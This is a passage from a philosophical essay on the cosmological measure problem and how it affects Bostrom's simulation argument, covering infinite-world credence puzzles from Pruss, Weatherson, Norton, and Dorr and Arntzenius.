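Guth and Vanchurin keep time infinite and accept the shifted odds. They compare the cutoff to the largest number in a list of integers. Half of the integers up to 1,000 exceed 1,000 when doubled, and the same is true for any limit, yet no one concludes that the integers end. They think the sleepers' odds change because the short sleepers' awakenings are counted earlier, and the statistics of an infinite set depend on its order. This is the regrouping problem, with the awakenings ordered by time. They claim only that such a measure is consistent, and say they know of no physical mechanism that would make it the correct one.

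Guth and Vanchurin also work out what happens to bets, which bears on Bostrom's betting argument for the bland indifference principle. The sleepers break even at odds of Z to 1 if they settle on waking, and at even odds if everyone settles after an hour. With a billion simulations per history and a delay of 6.9 e-folds, the fair odds are even if people bet on whether they are simulated and settle at once. The fair odds are a billion to one if the unsimulated settle, presumably through their heirs, only when the simulations of their history run. Guth and Vanchurin see no contradiction in results like these, because the two bets are about different questions. But someone who wants a single credence still has to choose between them. The effect matters to individuals who are unsure how much time has passed, and anyone who might be in a simulation is unsure of the date outside it.

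A more sceptical response keeps the sleepers' common-sense answer of 1/2. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox in this spirit, as an argument against every measure that relies on a geometric cutoff. For simulations, the corresponding view is that a history and its N copies should be counted together however far apart in time they are, which gives N/(N + 1). The intuition is strong, but it applies only to people connected by a local causal process, so it does not settle how to weigh civilisations in different pockets.

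### Where the measure problem stands

No measure is generally accepted. Janssen (June 2026) calls the problem unsolved, and *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a natural choice. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, but it studies a model in which every region ends up in the same vacuum, and it notes that the problem is less severe there.

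Cosmologists generally pick a measure that avoids the known failures. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) adopts the scale-factor cutoff because it is natural, fits the observed rate of cosmic acceleration and avoids the worst problems of earlier proposals. Freivogel had narrowed the candidates to that cutoff and the causal diamond in 2011. Several measures with quite different definitions are equivalent, so there are fewer distinct options than there seem to be. For example, the causal diamond gives the same results as a global cutoff based on light cones if the path used to define the diamond starts in the longest-lived vacuum with positive energy.

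Cosmologists eliminate measures by comparing their predictions with things we can observe, such as the age of the universe or the temperature of the background radiation. We cannot observe whether we are simulated, so this method cannot distinguish between two measures that agree about everything observable and differ only in the weight they give to computers that exist very late in the universe's history.

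Much of the recent work tries to derive a measure from fundamental physics. Friedrich, Hebecker and colleagues (2022), in *A Local Wheeler-DeWitt Measure for the String Landscape*, assume that a region bounded by a cosmic horizon has only finitely many degrees of freedom, and obtain probabilities from an equation for the quantum state of the universe instead of from a cutoff. *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes* (2024) develops this proposal and uses it to make predictions about inflation. Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, start from a closed universe, one with no outside, and calculate the probability of an observation given the data an observer already has. They leave open whether this method extends to a realistic cosmology, and list the conditions a theory of quantum gravity would have to meet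 for it to do so.

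## Whether the objection proves too much

### Testing theories in a big world

The measure objection seems to count against ordinary science as much as against the simulation argument, which may suggest that the objection is flawed. Bostrom makes this point in the FAQ, saying that we need some density measure of observations "quite independently of the simulation argument".

His reason comes from the 2002 paper on self-locating belief, where Bostrom defines a Big World as one so large and random that every possible human observation almost certainly occurs somewhere. For example, black holes emit particles at random, so each black hole has a minuscule chance of emitting any object, including a human brain in any given state. If there are infinitely many black holes, brains in every possible state appear with probability 1.

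Now take a theory T1, on which the background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, as we observe, and a rival T2, on which it is 3.1 kelvin. If both describe a Big World, both imply that someone somewhere observes 2.7 kelvin. Let E be the statement that someone does. Bayes's theorem gives

P(T1 | E) / P(T2 | E) = [P(E | T1) / P(E | T2)] × [P(T1) / P(T2)]

Both theories make E practically certain, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the observation leaves the odds unchanged. Insisting that our instruments work does not help, because a fluctuation can produce a working instrument, and surroundings for it to measure, along with the observer. This is worse than the familiar difficulty that one can always save a theory by adjusting some other assumption, because here the observation does not even make T2 less probable.

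Bostrom regards this conclusion as absurd and traces it to a poor description of the evidence. Our evidence is that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin, and he proposes that we reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. He illustrates this with a coin toss that creates three people. If it lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and if it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. If you find that your beard is black, your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, our measurement supports T1 over T2, because nearly everyone who measures the background radiation finds 2.7 kelvin if T1 is true, and hardly anyone does if T2 is true.

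That last step relies on a fraction of observers, which is why Bostrom assumed a finite population. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, shows the problem without this assumption. If some lakes hold mostly large fish and others mostly small ones, catching a large fish is evidence about which kind of lake you have. But if every lake holds infinitely many fish of both sizes, it is not clear what you should conclude. So anyone who dismisses the simulated fraction because infinity divided by infinity is undefined seems bound to dismiss our evidence about the background temperature too.

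### Accepting the sceptical result

Pruss (2013) accepts this consequence in *The Measure Problem*. He considers someone who knows that infinitely many observers in their position will see a certain result and infinitely many will not, and who cannot tell themselves apart from any of the others. He claims that this person can say at most that their probability of seeing the result lies somewhere between 0 and 1. In an infinite world this applies to the roll of a die, since infinitely many people with your memories roll a one and infinitely many do not. He concludes that "all empirical science is overthrown", and that any scientific argument for such a world therefore undermines itself.

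If Pruss is right, the measure objection loses the scientific support for its second premise, that the world contains infinitely many observers of both kinds. This would not give us reason to think the world is finite, where Bostrom's formula works, because an argument that undermines itself does not support the opposite conclusion. Anyone who still gives an infinite world some credence would have no definite credence about the simulated fraction, or about the die.

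We may be able to keep the usual credence about a die roll while giving up the credence based on the simulated fraction. A die has a physical chance of 1/6 of landing on one, and under a widely held principle, which the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle, your credence should match a known chance. This requires no counting of observers. Nothing comparable fixes a credence about being simulated, because no physical process picked you at random from the simulated and the unsimulated. Bostrom himself says that his sampling assumption does not posit a mechanism that assigns souls to bodies. This reasoning is harder to apply to the background temperature, because physical chance determines how a normal instrument is likely to behave, but not how confident you should be that you are a normal observer with a normal instrument.

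Pruss has a puzzle that raises a problem even for the die. Infinitely many people each roll a die without seeing the result. On day 1 the organisers pair everyone who rolled a one with someone who did not, and put the name of the person who rolled the one in a sealed chest in the pair's room. They do the same for twos on day 2, and so on for six days. On day 1 you see Smith in a room with Jones. The chest contains exactly one of their names, and nothing favours either, so the probability that it is Smith's seems to be 1/2. But Smith's name goes into a chest on only one of the six days, so the six daily probabilities must add up to 1, but six halves add up to 3. If the probability is instead 1/6 for both Smith and Jones, the two add up to only 1/3, although the chest certainly holds one of the names. Pruss argues that both answers lead to a contradiction. In practice nobody arranges infinitely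 many people this way, and a defender of physical chance could say that the answer of 1/6 is in doubt only because of the pairing.

### Whether credence can ignore labels

Dorr and Arntzenius reject the assumption behind Pruss's scepticism because they see no reason to think that a proportion of observers is the only possible basis for preferring one credence to another. They argue mainly against the principle behind the Chessboard contradiction, which they call permutation-invariance. Under this principle, reordering people should make no difference to anyone's credence, whatever one-to-one relabelling of the observers is used.

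Applied to simulations, the principle leads to a contradiction in a few steps. Let A be the set of simulated people, and split it into two infinite halves, A1 and A2. Each of these three sets is infinite and leaves infinitely many people outside it, so one relabelling turns A into A1 and another turns A into A2. The principle therefore requires P(A) = P(A1) = P(A2). But you are in A exactly when you are in one of its halves, so

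P(A) = P(A1) + P(A2) = 2P(A)

and P(A) must be 0. By the same reasoning the probability of being unsimulated is 0, although everyone is one or the other. Pruss states the general theorem, that no probability measure on a countably infinite set can survive every relabelling if it covers even one infinite set with an infinite complement.

Dorr and Arntzenius call their version of the contradiction a decisive reason to give up the principle. Pruss finds the principle more compelling than they do. He imagines an angel who tells you that one of infinitely many red and blue balls has your name inside, and that you will win a million dollars if that ball is blue. You ask the angel to line up the balls so that the red ones occupy only positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Blue balls now fill almost the whole line, but you have not improved your chances. He infers that physical arrangement should not affect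 probabilities, yet every proposed measure depends on it.

The example is convincing about moving the balls after someone has chosen the one with your name. It doesn't settle how confident you should have been initially, and the theorem rules out any answer that ignores arrangement. But because of the example, anyone who defends a measure based on position must explain why one arrangement, rather than a later one, sets your credence.

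The philosopher of science John Norton keeps the principle, which he calls label independence, and gives up ordinary probability for infinite lotteries and for eternal inflation. As *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) summarises his view, two sets of outcomes have the same chance if the sets are the same size and their complements are too, and chances are no longer additive. Being simulated would then have the same chance as being unsimulated, but also the same chance as being simulated and left-handed, so "the same chance" does not mean one half. Norton accepts that his view makes it impossible to predict the kind of observations that could decide for or against eternal inflation. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* disputes his negative results. Pruss (2020), in *label independence and lotteries*, asks how little of probability theory one has to assume for label independence to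 produce a contradiction.

### Equal credence over infinitely many people

If we drop permutation-invariance but still treat any two individuals alike, each person must have probability zero, while the whole population has probability 1. This violates countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities holds equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists, following Bruno de Finetti, reject the axiom for this reason, and Dorr and Arntzenius do not require it.

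Weatherson (2005) shows a problem with giving up countable additivity to allow equal credence over infinitely many possibilities. In his example, a villain makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and writes a serial number, invisible to her, on each left leg. The duplicates live for ever, but every fifty years he wipes their memories and records the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right. If the left number is 57, only 58 values of the right number would make this true and infinitely many would make it false, so equal credence gives it a probability of 0. The same holds for any other left number. But if the right number is 68, only 68 values of the left number would make it false, so its probability is 1, as it is for any other right number. Morgan can therefore predict that learning her left number would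 make her certain that the answer is no, and that learning her right number would make her certain that it is yes.

Her credences violate conglomerability, a plausible rule. If you would have the same credence in a claim whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, you should have that credence already. Pruss illustrates the failure with a bet. Two players each draw a whole number, with every number equally likely, and the higher number wins. Whatever number you see, you will be certain that your opponent's is higher, so you will accept a bet that pays you $1 if it is and costs you $1,000 if it is not. Before looking, you can see that this bet is terrible, so you should be willing to pay $500 not to see your number.

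Regrouped simulations have the same feature. Suppose your measure gives a simulated share of 0.999, and someone pairs each unsimulated history with one simulated history and tells you which pair yours belongs to. If you treat the members of a pair alike, your credence that you are simulated would drop to 0.5, and you know this before you hear which pair it is. Pruss concludes that no measure which treats observers alike is fit to guide belief, though he allows that physicists may never meet such cases in practice. This part of his argument does not apply to measures like the causal diamond, which count only finitely many of the observers.

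Weatherson admits that the case of Morgan is not conclusive, but he shows that the problem can arise even when the population is finite with probability 1. In another of his stories, a die is rolled to decide the fate of a group of people. If it lands on six, they are tortured and the process ends. Otherwise they are released, two duplicates of each are made, and the die is rolled again for the new group. The holder of any given serial number has a 1/6 chance of being tortured, but whatever the total number of people, more than half of them are tortured. The *expected* population is still infinite, so the story does not show that the problem arises in finite worlds in general.

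Weatherson's own remedy is to distinguish risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces a risk and has good reason to assign each slot a definite probability, but someone who might be any of several duplicates is merely uncertain. Weatherson represents such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which give each possibility a range of values. Two duplicates can receive the same range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1, so he treats them symmetrically without giving each a credence of one half. For an infinite world, this comes close to the measure objection's conclusion. But Weatherson would also withhold a precise credence in many finite cases, so a critic who follows him can reject the bland indifference principle without appealing to infinite worlds.

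### Averaging over measures

Dorr and Arntzenius think that infinite worlds leave us with definite credences, and that these come from the kind of averaging they recommend for Uneven Road. For a fully specified description H of the world, their proposal is

C(I am F | H) = Σ w_i μ_i(F)

Here C is your credence before you take any evidence into account, F is a property such as being simulated, and each μ_i is a simple measure that gives F a share. The weights w_i add up to 1, and simpler measures generally get larger ones. When you then take account of your evidence E, each measure's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to E, so that

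C(I am F | E, H) = Σ w_i μ_i(E) μ_i(F | E) / Σ w_i μ_i(E)

where μ_i(F | E) is the share of F among observers who have that evidence.

As an example with simulations, suppose two measures have equal weights. The simulated share of people with our evidence is 0.999 under the first measure and 0.001 under the second.

| How well the measures fit our evidence | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|
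| Equally well | 0.5 |
| The second makes it 10 times less likely | 0.908 |
| The second makes it 10^10 times less likely | 0.999 |
| The first makes it 10^10 times less likely | 0.001 |

The proper-time cutoff fits the third row. It can put the simulated share near zero, but it also makes our evidence extremely improbable because of the youngness paradox, so that low share hardly affects the average.

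Dorr and Arntzenius think this matches what cosmologists do. When a measure implies that nearly everyone is a Boltzmann baby, cosmologists look for another simple measure rather than abandon their model of the universe or worry that they are Boltzmann babies. On this view, the measure problem is no reason to disbelieve in an infinite world, and Pruss's charge of self-undermining fails. We would have a reason to reject the theory only if every simple measure made our evidence vanishingly improbable.

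The proposal does not let Bostrom choose whichever measure suits him. Dorr and Arntzenius reject the view that any sufficiently simple measure is a reasonable basis for belief, because a credence near 0 or 1 would be dogmatic where simple measures conflict. They also see no good reason to accept Max Tegmark's suggestion that there is a measure "that nature subscribes to", meaning one that is correct as a matter of physical fact. So a defender who adopts their proposal should not say that the simulated fraction has a true value we have yet to discover.

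Its weak point is that Dorr and Arntzenius give no formula for the weights and doubt that simplicity has a uniquely correct definition. If the first measure's weight could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the first row of the table becomes a range from about 0.1 to 0.9, while the third row stays at 0.999. Vague weights are harmless when the evidence strongly favors one measure, but the objection is most serious when the evidence does not distinguish between the measures.

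### Some measure, or one that favours simulation

Bostrom's reply assumes that science needs a way of counting observers, which is disputable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws on work by Hutter and Müller on universal induction, a general method of prediction that favours simple patterns. It argues that people who reason in this way will regard themselves as ordinary observers and make ordinary predictions even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. If that is right, science does not need a measure over observers, but the simulation argument is still in trouble, because the existence of many simulated people need not make you confident that you are one of them. Simulated people may still differ from Boltzmann brains in this respect, because a simulated life can be as orderly as an unsimulated one, while a Boltzmann brain's experience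 is usually less orderly.

Suppose that science does need a measure. The simulation argument needs one that also puts the simulated share near 1, and success with the background temperature does not guarantee that. Let a fraction p of simulated observers find 2.7 kelvin, and the same fraction p of unsimulated ones, as we would expect if the simulations are faithful copies. Now give simulated people any total share a, and leave the proportions within each group as they were. The share of all observers who find 2.7 kelvin is

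ap + (1 − a)p = p

whatever the value of a. A measure can therefore make every ordinary observation exactly as common as it should be and still give simulated people almost no weight.

The obvious answer is that a rule that mentions simulated people in order to give them less weight is contrived, and Dorr and Arntzenius would give it little credence. The critic needs a simple measure that treats simulated people differently without singling them out, for instance one that weights people by when and where they live. Another possibility is that running a simulation adds no weight, which would make Bostrom's count of computer runs irrelevant. Tegmark believes that every mathematical structure exists, including every possible simulation, and he questions whether running a simulation on a computer makes it exist any "more".

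In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) defends a version of the simulation argument that does not rest on estimates of future computing power. It says that you cannot give much credence to being unsimulated in a world where almost everyone with experiences like yours is simulated, unless the rest of your evidence tells you which kind you are. But "almost everyone" refers to a ratio, so this version has the same gap. Carlsmith raises the problem of infinite worlds at the end of his chapter on simulation arguments, where he says that these arguments "work best in finite worlds" and that the hypersphere rule "faces significant problems". He notes that cosmologists face the same difficulty, but he does not treat this as a solution and leaves open how to apply the argument to an infinite world.

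Bostrom's defender can still narrow the gap without settling on a single measure, as cosmologists sometimes do. *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, for example, ranks three kinds of universe by probability without calculating the probabilities in detail, because any large finite patch of the first kind contains infinitely many patches of the other two. The defender could similarly claim that most measures give an original and its copies almost the same weight if the copies run soon afterwards and nearby, as the delay calculation showed for the scale-factor cutoff.

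Bostrom's 2003 estimates suggest that civilisations could easily run a billion ancestor-simulations within decades. At one per second, this would take about 32 years, so a critic who relies on long delays must explain why civilisations would wait.
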